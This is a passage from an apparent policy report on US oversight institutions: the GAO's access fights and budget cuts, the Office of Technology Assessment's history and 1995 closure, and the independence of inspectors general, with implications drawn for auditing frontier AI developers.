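The GAO can only recommend changes, so one measure of its influence is how often agencies adopt them. The GAO usually measures this after four years, to give agencies time to act, and in the early 2020s the rate was roughly three-quarters. The GAO has made more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and Brown reported that agencies had carried out about 84% of them by August 2025.

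These shares give a recommendation to update a manual the same weight as one to fix a failing weapons programme. GAO's own staff also judge whether an agency has done enough, and an office that wants a high score has some reason to recommend what agencies will accept. Some agencies would have made the recommended changes anyway. Transparency experts cited by the Daily Herald say a directive the White House sent to agencies in April 2026 could reduce their use of GAO recommendations.

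The GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2026 claimed $62.5 billion in financial benefits from the office's work, about $69 for each dollar of its budget. To claim a benefit, staff must document a link between the GAO's work and what Congress or an agency did. They normally take the estimate from another source, such as the agency or the CBO, and subtract the costs of the change. The GAO counts savings that will arrive over several years all at once, at their present value, so the ratio compares several years of savings with one year's budget.

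Some results can be clearly traced to the GAO's work. The office recommended that the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury to help stop payments to dead people. Congress then required this for a three-year trial, and in the first year the Treasury identified, prevented or recovered $109 million in payment errors.

In larger cases the GAO's share of the credit is harder to judge. Brown also lists a provision of the 2025 tax and spending law that limits the taxes states can use to fund their share of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The CBO estimated that the provision would save the federal government $191 billion over ten years. The GAO's work contributed to it, but lawmakers badly needed spending cuts to offset the law's tax cuts and might have included it anyway. Much of the federal saving is also a loss to states or patients,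 so what the GAO counts as a financial benefit is not always a gain to the public.

Even if nine-tenths of the claimed benefits would have come about without the GAO, the office would still save about $7 for every dollar it costs. The figures also leave out waste that officials avoid because they expect an audit. The GAO therefore probably pays for itself, but the $69 figure is a poor guide to how much it adds.

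### Refusals since 2025

The GAO has had much more trouble getting records during President Trump's second term. Its leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues" over the past year and a half, according to NOTUS. They named OMB and the housing, commerce and education departments among the least cooperative agencies. Some agencies refused to provide records that they had previously supplied without difficulty. For a study of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, auditors had to rely on public court filings, official notices and press releases.

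The GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said the office was still getting what it needed for most of its work. She may be right, but the office does not count how many of its audits run into refusals, so Congress cannot tell how much information is missing.

The clearest failure concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation. For 18 months the GAO examined what DOGE teams could do with the computer systems of six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reported in September that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies, but that the GAO could not establish how much access they had. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs answered none of the GAO's questions. Three others cited lawsuits or the nature of the information,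 though the GAO must keep records as confidential as the agency does and had received similar material in earlier audits.

The sixth agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, argued that the GAO had no authority to start an audit at the request of a ranking member, a committee's most senior minority-party member. The law does not list ranking members among those who can require an evaluation, but it lets the comptroller general start one on his or her own initiative, so the objection is weak. The objection will lose most of its practical importance when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, since many of the ranking members who made these requests will probably become chairs.

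### Rulings on withheld money

Under the 1974 impoundment act, the GAO also reports to Congress on whether the president is withholding money legally. On September 25, 2026 Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programmes. Congress has 45 days to respond to such a request, but only five remained in the fiscal year and the House was in recess until after the elections, so the money would expire before Congress could vote. This manoeuvre is known as a pocket rescission.

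The GAO ruled four days later that this was illegal. OMB's director, Russell Vought, rejected the ruling the same day and called the office "hyper partisan". The ruling was unlikely to have any practical effect unless the GAO went to court, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The GAO needed no hidden records because the president had announced the plan himself. It ruled before the money expired but had no power to release the funds.

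Parties other than the GAO may be unable to enforce the 1974 act. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, reports that Trump used the same manoeuvre in 2025 to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Aid organisations sued, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep the money frozen. In a brief order, the Court found that the administration had made a sufficient showing that the law did not allow the lawsuit, but it did not settle the question. If only the comptroller general can sue under the act, its enforcement depends on an official who a court has already ruled once lacked standing to sue.

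### Budget cuts and the succession

Congress funds the GAO, and the majority party may dislike audits of a president from its own party. In 2025 a House panel voted to cut the office's funding by about half (MeriTalk, *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget*), but the final budget left its appropriation unchanged at $811.9 million. On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee approved a $200 million cut for the following year and a limit on the GAO's ability to sue for records. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and abuse, warned in its letter *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026) that the cut would eliminate 1,000 jobs. The office is shrinking even without that cut, because its appropriation has been flat since 2024 while its costs have grown. Its 2027 budget request would support 3,210 posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

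The office has also lacked a permanent head since Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. Under a 1980 law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes two past selections. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names and President Reagan chose one. After the next vacancy, in 1996, the two parties sent President Clinton separate lists. He nominated Walker, who was on both, and the Senate confirmed him more than two years after his predecessor left.

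In November 2026 Republican leaders skipped the commission. Staff of the responsible Senate committee asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until 8 a.m. the next day. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, who would be auditing the office he had just left. Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* that Ueland promised to oversee the administration and said he had hardly discussed the job with Vought.

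The committee had approved Ueland by December 1 (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*), but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, kept the nomination out of a group vote planned for that month. Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) reports that Tillis objected to how the White House chose Ueland, not to Ueland personally. If the Senate confirms Ueland in December, the new Congress will find it very hard to remove him before the end of 2041. A comptroller general's long term gives protection from later presidents, but it also gives the president who fills the vacancy unusually lasting influence.

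### Private companies and AI developers

The GAO's right to records mainly covers federal agencies. The comptroller general can subpoena a private company's records only if another law or an agreement already gives the GAO access to them. Government contracts often give this access, but only to records that bear directly on the contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court refused the GAO access to records of a drug company's general research and marketing costs, although the company sold medicines to the government. A frontier developer that sells the government access to a model could probably argue, on similar grounds, that the contract does not give the GAO access to records of safety tests it ran for all its customers.

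Congress can extend the GAO's access to private entities' records. A law passed during the Covid-19 pandemic, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers*, let the GAO examine the records of private entities that received pandemic aid and interview their staff. But that access applied only to recipients of public money, and a developer can train and release a model without any. The GAO's technology assessment team has published reports on generative AI, but it has no general right to demand a developer's internal test results.

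The GAO has a right to the records that agencies hold about AI companies, including those of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It could use them to check whether the centre tests models competently and reports its findings faithfully. But it would see only what developers had already given the government, and it would have to get the records from a department that GAO leaders described as among the least cooperative. If the president designated some of the testing as counterintelligence, the comptroller general could not sue for records of that testing.

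## The Office of Technology Assessment: expert advice that Congress could abolish

Congress also had an agency for judging new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

The case for the OTA was that Congress depended on others for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took expert advice on big scientific programmes from the people who had devised them, "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". Many of the government's other scientific advisers worked for the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that Congress wanted early warning of the benefits and harms of new technologies from a source that answered only to Congress.

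### How the office worked

A board of twelve legislators, three from each party in each chamber, governed the OTA. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner, but neither party could do so alone if all twelve members voted. Committee chairs, the director and the board itself could propose a full study, and the board decided whether it went ahead. Much of the bargaining took place before the board's meetings, which averaged less than an hour. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that OTA staff often suggested a study to a committee, which then "requested" it.

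A small in-house team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, ran each study. Contractors in universities and industry did large parts of the work. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, business, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the study, and up to 100 outsiders might review the draft. Government agencies could comment too, but the team decided which criticisms to accept. The director and then the board approved the final report, which set out options without recommending one. A report took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average.

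The law required federal agencies to give the OTA information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. But the law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's experiments.

In January 1984 the OTA had 139 permanent staff and a budget of $14.6 million, and it hired some 2,000 outside experts a year (Burnham, 1984, *Little-Known Agency Draws Worldwide Interest*). It produced about 750 reports and papers over its lifetime. Hiring outsiders let a small office cover subjects from applied genetics to nuclear war, but it also invited complaints about whom the office had chosen.

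### The 1984 missile defence paper

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence against nuclear missiles, a plan soon nicknamed Star Wars. The OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a former employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to write a background paper. Carter had full access to classified material for *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) but needed little of it, because the important points followed from well-known physics.

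The paper examined lasers and other weapons that would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads. The American MX missile's engines burned for about three minutes, until it was 200 km high. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size, with a 25% smaller payload, could finish burning in under a minute at 80 to 90 km. The defence would then have less than a third as long to fire, and the atmosphere would block some of its weapons. The Soviet Union could therefore make much of a very expensive system ineffective by redesigning its missiles. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy.

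Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, asked the OTA to publish the paper before a hearing in April 1984. On June 4 the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked the OTA's director, John Gibbons, to withdraw it. The Pentagon alleged that the paper contained many errors and false conclusions, and some senators believed it had revealed secrets.

Gibbons asked three experts to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired general Glenn Kent and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. They advised him not to withdraw the paper, and he followed their advice. The review was not fully independent. Townes publicly opposed Reagan's plan, Carter thanked Kent in the paper for his help, and Perry became chairman of the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory council while Gibbons was director, according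 to one of the office's annual reports.

The finding survived mainly because the Pentagon could make requests but had no say over Gibbons's job or the OTA's budget, and Gibbons's board was unlikely to dismiss him without support from both parties. It also helped that senators had requested publication. When another senator asked the FBI to investigate the alleged leak, the bureau declined, arguing in part that publication at the request of senators had made the question moot. Carter's reasoning was also easy to check, since any rocket engineer could work out how fast a missile might burn.

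The OTA's procedures for keeping studies balanced gave the paper little protection, because background papers did not need the board's approval. Carter's paper cost $29,700, $300 below the director's limit for spending without the board's consent, and the OTA sent it to board members the day before its release. Critics could therefore attack it as one consultant's opinion, while many commentators mistook it for the OTA's official view. Warner proposed requiring board approval for everything the office published. Approval would have given the paper more weight, but supporters of missile defence could have used the process to delay it until after the hearing.

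For its full study of missile defence, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put Carter on an advisory panel with Frederick Seitz, one of the scientists who had attacked his paper. In a later report, in 1988, the OTA concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected the report. The OTA could give Congress unwelcome findings, but neither Congress nor the Pentagon had to act on them.

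The OTA also made enemies with these studies. In March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, Republican senator Ted Stevens, the board's vice-chairman, worried that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the OTA.

### The 1995 closure

Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995 after promising to shrink its staff. Critics of the OTA objected to its cost, about $22 million a year, and had several other complaints.

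One criticism of the OTA was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. The OTA's defenders pointed out that its staff also testified, briefed committees and wrote shorter papers while the long studies were under way. This is only partly convincing, because the quick advice had not gone through the panels and reviews that made the reports credible. Carter's paper, for example, arrived in time for its hearing but was much easier to attack than a full report.

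Ron Packard, the House Republican in charge of the spending bill, argued that the OTA duplicated other agencies, though he admitted it had done a good job. He expected the GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' research questions, to take over any essential work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that the GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that Congress was likely to cut these agencies' budgets as well. Congress did cut their budgets, and the GAO lost more than a quarter of its staff between 1994 and 1997.

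Many Republicans also thought the OTA was biased towards Democrats, who had dominated Congress for most of the office's existence. The evidence for this was mixed. Critics cited the missile defence work and the early influence of Senator Edward Kennedy, but even Warner thought the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of the GAO and the CBO. The suspicion persisted even though the two parties had equal numbers on the OTA's board, partly because committee requests had to come from chairs, who belonged to the majority party.

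The financial case for closing the OTA was weak. The office would have covered its annual cost of $22 million if its advice raised the chance of avoiding a $2.2 billion mistake by one percentage point each year. But nobody could show which mistakes it had prevented, while the saving from closing it would appear in the next budget.

The House voted at one point to transfer the OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service. Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican who supported a transfer, said it would cut the budget to $15 million and eliminate 50 of 190 jobs. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the final law funded only an orderly closure.

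The CBO survived the same Congress, which needed the CBO's estimates to enforce the budget rules, but no rule required a committee to consult the OTA before voting. The OTA's board could not save the office either, and the House did not formally appoint its board members that year. The board's equal split between the parties made it hard for one party to suppress a finding, but a simple majority in Congress could still end the OTA's funding.

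### What happens when a legislature loses staff

The OTA was a small part of a larger reduction in congressional staff. The table combines House committee staff counts from Petersen's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023) with agency figures from Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017).

| Staff | 1994 | 1997 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,947 | 1,277 | 1,255 |
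| GAO | 4,572 | 3,341 | 2,989 |
| Congressional Research Service | 835 | 726 | 609 |
| CBO | 218 | 232 | 235 |
| OTA | 143 | 0 | 0 |

House committees lost 35% of their staff in a single year, from 1994 to 1995, and by 2023 they were down to 1,170.

Research on executive orders, the president's binding instructions to federal agencies, provides evidence that such losses weaken Congress. A president facing a hostile Congress has more reason to act alone, but a well-staffed Congress can write tighter laws and watch more closely. Bolton and Thrower (2016), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, tested which effect was stronger. They counted non-ceremonial orders for each year from 1905 to 2013 and split the period at 1945, around the time Congress greatly enlarged its committee staffs. They compared years of divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least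 one chamber, with other years, holding the president constant and allowing for war, inflation and the size of federal spending.

Before 1945, the coefficient on divided government was 0.44. The model uses logarithms, so this means *e*^0.44 = 1.55 times as many orders, an increase of 55%. From 1945 the coefficient was −0.11, a decrease of about 10%. To test whether staff explained the reversal, Bolton and Thrower also ran a model of 1905 to 2009 in which the coefficient depended on *S*, the number of committee staff in both chambers:

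*1.68 − 0.24 ln(S)*

With 300 staff, roughly the number in 1914, the formula gives 36% more orders under divided government. The effect disappears at around 1,100 staff, and with 2,000 the formula gives 13% fewer orders. Cutting those 2,000 staff by a third would shrink the reduction from 13% to about 5%. On these estimates, cuts on the scale of 1995 would weaken Congress's restraint on the president without eliminating it. Consistent with this, Bolton and Thrower found in a separate check that divided government still reduced the number of orders between 1995 and 2013.

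The study has important limits. Only six of the forty years before 1945 had divided government, although other measures of disagreement gave similar results. Bolton and Thrower had to estimate staff numbers for most years before 1970 by drawing straight lines between known values. The presidency, the courts and administrative law also changed around the 1940s, so some of the effect attributed to staff may come from other reforms. Counting orders also treats major and minor ones alike and misses cases where presidents switch to memoranda.

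The study supports the broader claim that a legislature needs resources to use its formal authority, but it did not measure the effect of the OTA or of scientific advice. *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (Barber, Bolton and Thrower, 2019), a follow-up covering more than 24,000 orders by state governors, likewise found that governors' use of orders depended on whether the legislature could retaliate.

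### Substitutes and attempts at revival

After 1995 Congress relied on outside bodies such as the National Academies and later turned to the GAO. The GAO did its first technology assessment, on biometric border checks, in 2002 and had completed only 16 by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team also audits federal research programmes and supports other auditors, so only part of it does the OTA's old job. Brown listed 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019, eight of them about AI.

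The team can use the GAO's legal right to agency records, and it is harder to single out for closure because it belongs to a much larger agency. But its funding still depends on the annual spending bill. When the House proposed halving the GAO's budget in 2025, officials worried that they might have to eliminate technology assessment entirely, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*.

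Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted for $6 million to do this in 2019, but the final law left the money out. The same year, a National Academy of Public Administration study commissioned by Congress recommended strengthening the GAO and the research service and adding a congressional science adviser. The study did not assess reviving the OTA, and a member of its panel doubted that support would last because Congress had declined to restore the office for 25 years. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports continuing doubts, particularly among conservatives, about the office's effectiveness and political baggage.

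For advice on AI in 2026, Congress has the GAO's team, the research service and its own committee and office staff. The GAO runs weekly information sessions for congressional staff on science, technology and spending law. In fiscal year 2025 it gave members technical help more than 640 times, about a third of the time on spending law. But the GAO is shrinking. Nehls reports in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that House staffing also began to fall again in 2025, with interns increasingly replacing permanent junior staff.

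These people can explain a developer's safety report to a committee, but Congress has no staff set up to rerun the tests behind it. Reviving the OTA under its existing law would only partly solve this problem. The office could pay outsiders to test a model, but its staff could not run their own testing laboratory unless Congress lifted the 1972 ban on test facilities.

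## Inspectors general: watchdogs inside the agencies they examine

The GAO examines federal agencies from outside, but most large agencies also house an inspector general, an official whose auditors and investigators examine that agency alone. Congress set up this system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, and by 2015 there were 72 federal inspectors general. Each works for both the head of the agency and Congress, who may need facts that lower-level officials would rather not share.

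### How the 1978 act works

In the large departments, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the president to choose inspectors for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing and law, without regard to party. The inspector reports to the agency head, who has general supervision of the office but usually may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. Inspectors hire their own staff. The agency may not give them any part in running its programmes, so that they do not audit their own decisions.

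Inspectors general have a right to see all records available to the agency that relate to its work. They can also subpoena documents from companies and other outsiders, and a court can enforce the subpoena. They cannot subpoena testimony, and the U.S. Code bars them from using subpoenas on federal agencies. If an agency unreasonably refuses to hand over a record, the inspector reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it. The inspector must also describe any interference in a twice-yearly report to Congress.

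The seven-day letter is a faster route for urgent matters. An inspector who learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency head immediately. Under the U.S. Code, the head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the responsible committees of Congress, and may add comments but may not withhold it. If an inspector discovers on a Monday that officials approved a product after deleting the results of failed safety tests, Congress should know by the following Monday, but the procedure does not take the product off the market.

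Inspectors can only recommend changes. Agency heads have six months to decide what to do about an audit's recommendations, and 12 months from the date of the report to finish. If they miss the second deadline, the inspector lists the matter in each half-yearly report until they act. An agency willing to put up with the embarrassment can ignore the recommendations indefinitely.

### The dispute over "all records"

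For two decades the Justice Department did not question its inspector general's right to records. The office received some of the department's most sensitive files for its reviews of the spies Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, the September 11 attacks and the surveillance programme that followed them. Then, in 2010 and 2011, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the department, concluded that the inspector general should not have grand jury material, wiretapped communications or certain consumer credit records. They listed about ten other categories that the FBI might have to withhold.

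The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, told a Senate committee that the refusals had delayed reviews of the Boston Marathon bombing, a botched gun-trafficking operation and the treatment of FBI whistleblowers (Horowitz, 2015, *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*). His office eventually got the records in every case, but sometimes only after months, and he usually had to take the matter to senior officials himself. Under the department's workaround, the attorney general or deputy could release the three kinds of information only after finding that the review would help them manage the department, so an inspector who suspected those two officials of wrongdoing would have needed their permission to investigate.

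Congress first tried to fix this through the budget. In December 2014 it barred the department from spending money to deny the inspector general timely access to records, unless the Inspector General Act expressly allowed the denial. The FBI did not change its position, and Horowitz reported four more failures to provide records on time.

The deputy attorney general had meanwhile asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the Justice Department, to settle the question. The office concluded in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015) that the department could share the disputed material in most circumstances but not all. The wiretap, grand jury and credit laws restrict disclosure in detail, and officials who break them can face penalties, whereas the 1978 act grants access to "all records" in general terms. Under a longstanding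 principle of interpretation, a general right overrides a specific secrecy law only if Congress has clearly indicated that it should. The office found no such indication in the act or its history, and it decided that the 2014 budget provision was not clear enough either.

The legal reasoning was respectable, and officials caught between two laws had good reason to want an answer. The department's witnesses, Perkins and Uriarte (2015), told the Senate that the department had directed its staff to provide everything the law permitted. But the answer left the department's employees to decide, request by request, what their inspector could see. The inspector had no obvious way to take the question to court, so unless Congress changed the law, the department bound by the access right also made the final decision about what that right meant.

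Horowitz warned that the damage would spread to other agencies, because early research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure. The Peace Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency had already contested their inspectors' access, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could not complete an audit because the department's lawyers thought sharing the records might break another law.

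Congress restored the right of access in two steps. It first passed a stronger budget provision for the rest of fiscal year 2016. In *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016), the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that the department now had to disregard the three secrecy laws when its inspector asked for records. The Inspector General Empowerment Act made the change permanent in December 2016. Inspectors now have access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a law expressly mentions the inspector general and limits access. Inspectors outside the Justice Department still need the attorney general's approval for grand jury material. The attorney general has 15 days to decide and may refuse only on listed grounds, such as a serious threat to national security.

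The repair came about 17 months after the legal opinion and six years after the FBI's first objections, even though the inspectors had strong support from both parties. A frontier AI developer may release several models in a year, so a dispute this long over a testing body's right of access would outlast many of the decisions the tests were meant to inform.

### Homeland Security in 2026

The 2016 act settled what the law means but gave inspectors no new way to enforce it. On March 2, 2026, Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. According to Pasternak, who studied inspectors general for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Cuffari reported that the department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, denied blocking his work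 and said he only needed to give details of what he was doing.

That demand matters because some department heads can stop their inspectors general's inquiries, and a secretary who knows the details of every inquiry can decide which ones to stop. A separate section of the act lets the homeland security secretary halt certain inquiries, and the attorney general has a similar power over those involving undercover operations, national security and other sensitive matters. Senator Duckworth complained in a letter to Noem that DHS's general counsel had emailed the inspector general's staff to remind them of this section. The DHS Office of Inspector General wrote in a letter that its broad right of access has only two exceptions, but it had no quicker remedy than telling Congress.

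### The dismissals of January 2025

The president can remove an inspector general at will, whereas only Congress can remove the comptroller general. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on his first day in office in 1981, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that later practice disfavoured removing them when a new president took office.

Congress has since tried to make removals slower and more public. A president must give both chambers written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* describes a bill the House passed after President Trump removed several inspectors in 2020, which would have allowed removal only for listed causes such as inefficiency or abuse of authority. That bill did not become law, but a weaker one did in December 2022. It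 requires the president to give a "substantive rationale" with detailed reasons specific to the case. It also limits the president's power to put an inspector on leave during the 30 days, because immediate leave would make the notice pointless.

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. Eight of the inspectors sued, including those for defence, health and veterans' affairs.

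The government argued that the president may remove inspectors "at any time and with no preconditions". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports its argument that the notice rule does not limit the removal power because the two are in separate sentences. On this reading, a president who skips the notice breaks a rule about communication, but the removal is still valid.

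Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the fired inspectors general. A court orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) explains that she found none, because Trump could send Congress the notice and remove them again 30 days later. She postponed the question of back pay.

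Her reasoning shows the weakness of a protection that is only procedural. The notice exists so that Congress can object before the inspector leaves, and Congress lost that chance. But the court had to measure the harm to the inspectors, who at worst had lost a month in office. If a court eventually awards them only pay for the missing 30 days, removing an inspector illegally will cost the government about a month's salary.

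### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Reyes was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide whether Congress may protect any senior executive official from dismissal. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whom Trump had removed although the law allowed removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind many independent US agencies. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it.

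Inspectors general never had protection from removal without cause, so the decision did not directly change their position, but it makes such protection harder to add. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court left the outer limits of executive power undefined. The Court did find that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Inspectors mostly examine their own agencies, which may help the case for protecting them. But they can subpoena companies, and many of their investigators can make arrests, so a court could well decide that the president must be free to remove them.

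Whether Congress can still require notice of a removal is a separate question. A notice rule delays a removal without restricting the reasons for it, so it interferes with the president less than the FTC's protection did. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may nonetheless cast doubt on removal procedures for inferior officers, who work under an official below the president. The inspectors' case may help settle the question. In July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for both sides to request a ruling without a trial.

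*Slaughter* matters even more for a future AI regulator. Congress can protect its own analysts from the president, as it does at the GAO, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* it cannot give those analysts the power to block dangerous models. It can give that power to an executive commission, but the president could now probably dismiss the commissioners at will. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal on the same day it decided *Slaughter*, but it cited the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could hardly claim. Congress could still require a quorum or votes from both parties before such a commission acted, but those rules would slow it down and might stop it from blocking a model in time.

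Staff below the top may be better protected from dismissal. In December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that a former immigration judge could challenge a dismissal based solely on the president's constitutional powers. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman 2026) is a similar case, about a prosecutor the department fired by email. Civil service law allows removal only for reasons that promote the efficiency of the service, after notice and a chance to respond. According to Wagner, Judge Jesse Furman upheld that protection in October. Higher courts may reverse these trial court rulings. If they stand, a president will find it harder to fire the people who test a model than the person who decides what to do with their results.

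### Acting inspectors, money and output

When an inspector general leaves, a deputy usually becomes acting head. The president may choose somebody else, but only from the staff of an inspector general's office, and the 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons for the choice. By late September 2025, Trump had replaced three acting inspectors general, including René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation of staff cuts. The timing does not prove that Rocque was replaced because of the report, but other acting inspectors could easily conclude that. Those who hope for the permanent job have another reason to avoid offending the president.

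The Senate had by then confirmed two of Trump's nominees, at the CIA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The new inspector general for veterans' affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary of the department she would now examine. Her experience there may help her investigations, but she will also be judging her former boss's decisions. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*, published in March 2026, reported that Trump had removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined.

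The White House also pressured the inspectors through their funding. Federal inspectors general share a council that trains their staff, sets standards and runs a website for their reports. In October 2025 OMB withheld the council's funding and the website went offline. OMB released part of the money the following month after Republican senators objected. The law gives individual inspectors' budgets some protection by requiring the president to show Congress what each inspector asked for and to pass on any complaint that the proposed budget would substantially inhibit the inspector's work. But it does not thereby require the executive to release money that Congress has already approved.

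It is hard to tell how much all this has reduced the inspectors' output. Horowitz told the Senate in 2015 that inspectors had saved taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars since 1978, but the figures the inspectors must publish do not measure savings directly. One is the total of "questioned costs", spending that auditors think broke a rule or lacked proper records. If auditors question $10 million, managers agree that $4 million was improper, and the agency recovers $1 million, the questioned costs are ten times the amount recovered.

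Counting reports is no better, because audits can take a year or more and offices were still publishing work in 2025 that the dismissed inspectors had begun. An intimidated office could also publish as many reports as before by choosing safer subjects. This resembles the type of collusion that Bac and Kucuksenel modelled, in which the supervisor stops looking. A list of inquiries that offices dropped or never opened would be better evidence, but nobody outside the offices can compile one.

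### Is an inside watchdog worth having?

Critics can fairly call inspectors general both captured and weak. They work in offices the agency provides, send their budget requests through its head and see its managers every week, which makes it easy to exchange the kind of favours Tirole described. They cannot order an agency to do anything. Since January 2025 they have also known that a president can fire them illegally and still keep them out of their jobs.

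But working inside an agency lets inspectors general see things that an outside auditor would struggle to find. They work permanently on one agency, can often search its databases themselves, and are well placed to hear employees' complaints. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's use of secret demands for records in counterterrorism cases, a subject on which the GAO might not even be able to sue for documents. There is also little sign that this closeness endangered secrets. In *All Means All*, testimony for the watchdog group POGO, Brian found no evidence that the inspector general's office had handled sensitive cases irresponsibly.

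The earlier split of *E*, the probability that an overseer is informed, shows when an inside staff is the better choice. Suppose an outside staff has a skill of 0.8, sees what it needs half the time and passes on 95% of its findings undistorted. Then *E* = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.38. An inside staff with the same skill sees what it needs 90% of the time but, under pressure, passes on only 70% of its findings undistorted, so *E* = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. It remains the better choice until the share it passes on falls below about 53%. But if the agency also cuts the inside staff's access to 50%, *E* drops to 0.28, below the outside staff's 0.38. These numbers are invented, but the Homeland Security dispute is about this kind of loss of access.

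An overseer can also use both an inspector general and an outside auditor. The auditor can check whether the inspector has stopped reporting, and the inspector can tell Congress which records the auditor should request. This works less well if one administration obstructs both. The Education Department, where Rocque reported stonewalling, was also among the agencies that GAO leaders found least cooperative.

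The Commerce Department's inspector general could give Congress an inside view of the department's AI testing centre, which has also had changes of leadership. The inspector has a right to the centre's records, including anything developers have given it, and could subpoena a developer's documents if they were relevant to the centre's work. Those documents could help the inspector check, for instance, whether the company had released the same model it supplied for testing. But the inspector could not take over the testing, because that is part of running the department's programmes, and would send any seven-day letter to Congress through the commerce secretary.

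## The UK AI Security Institute: large staff, voluntary access

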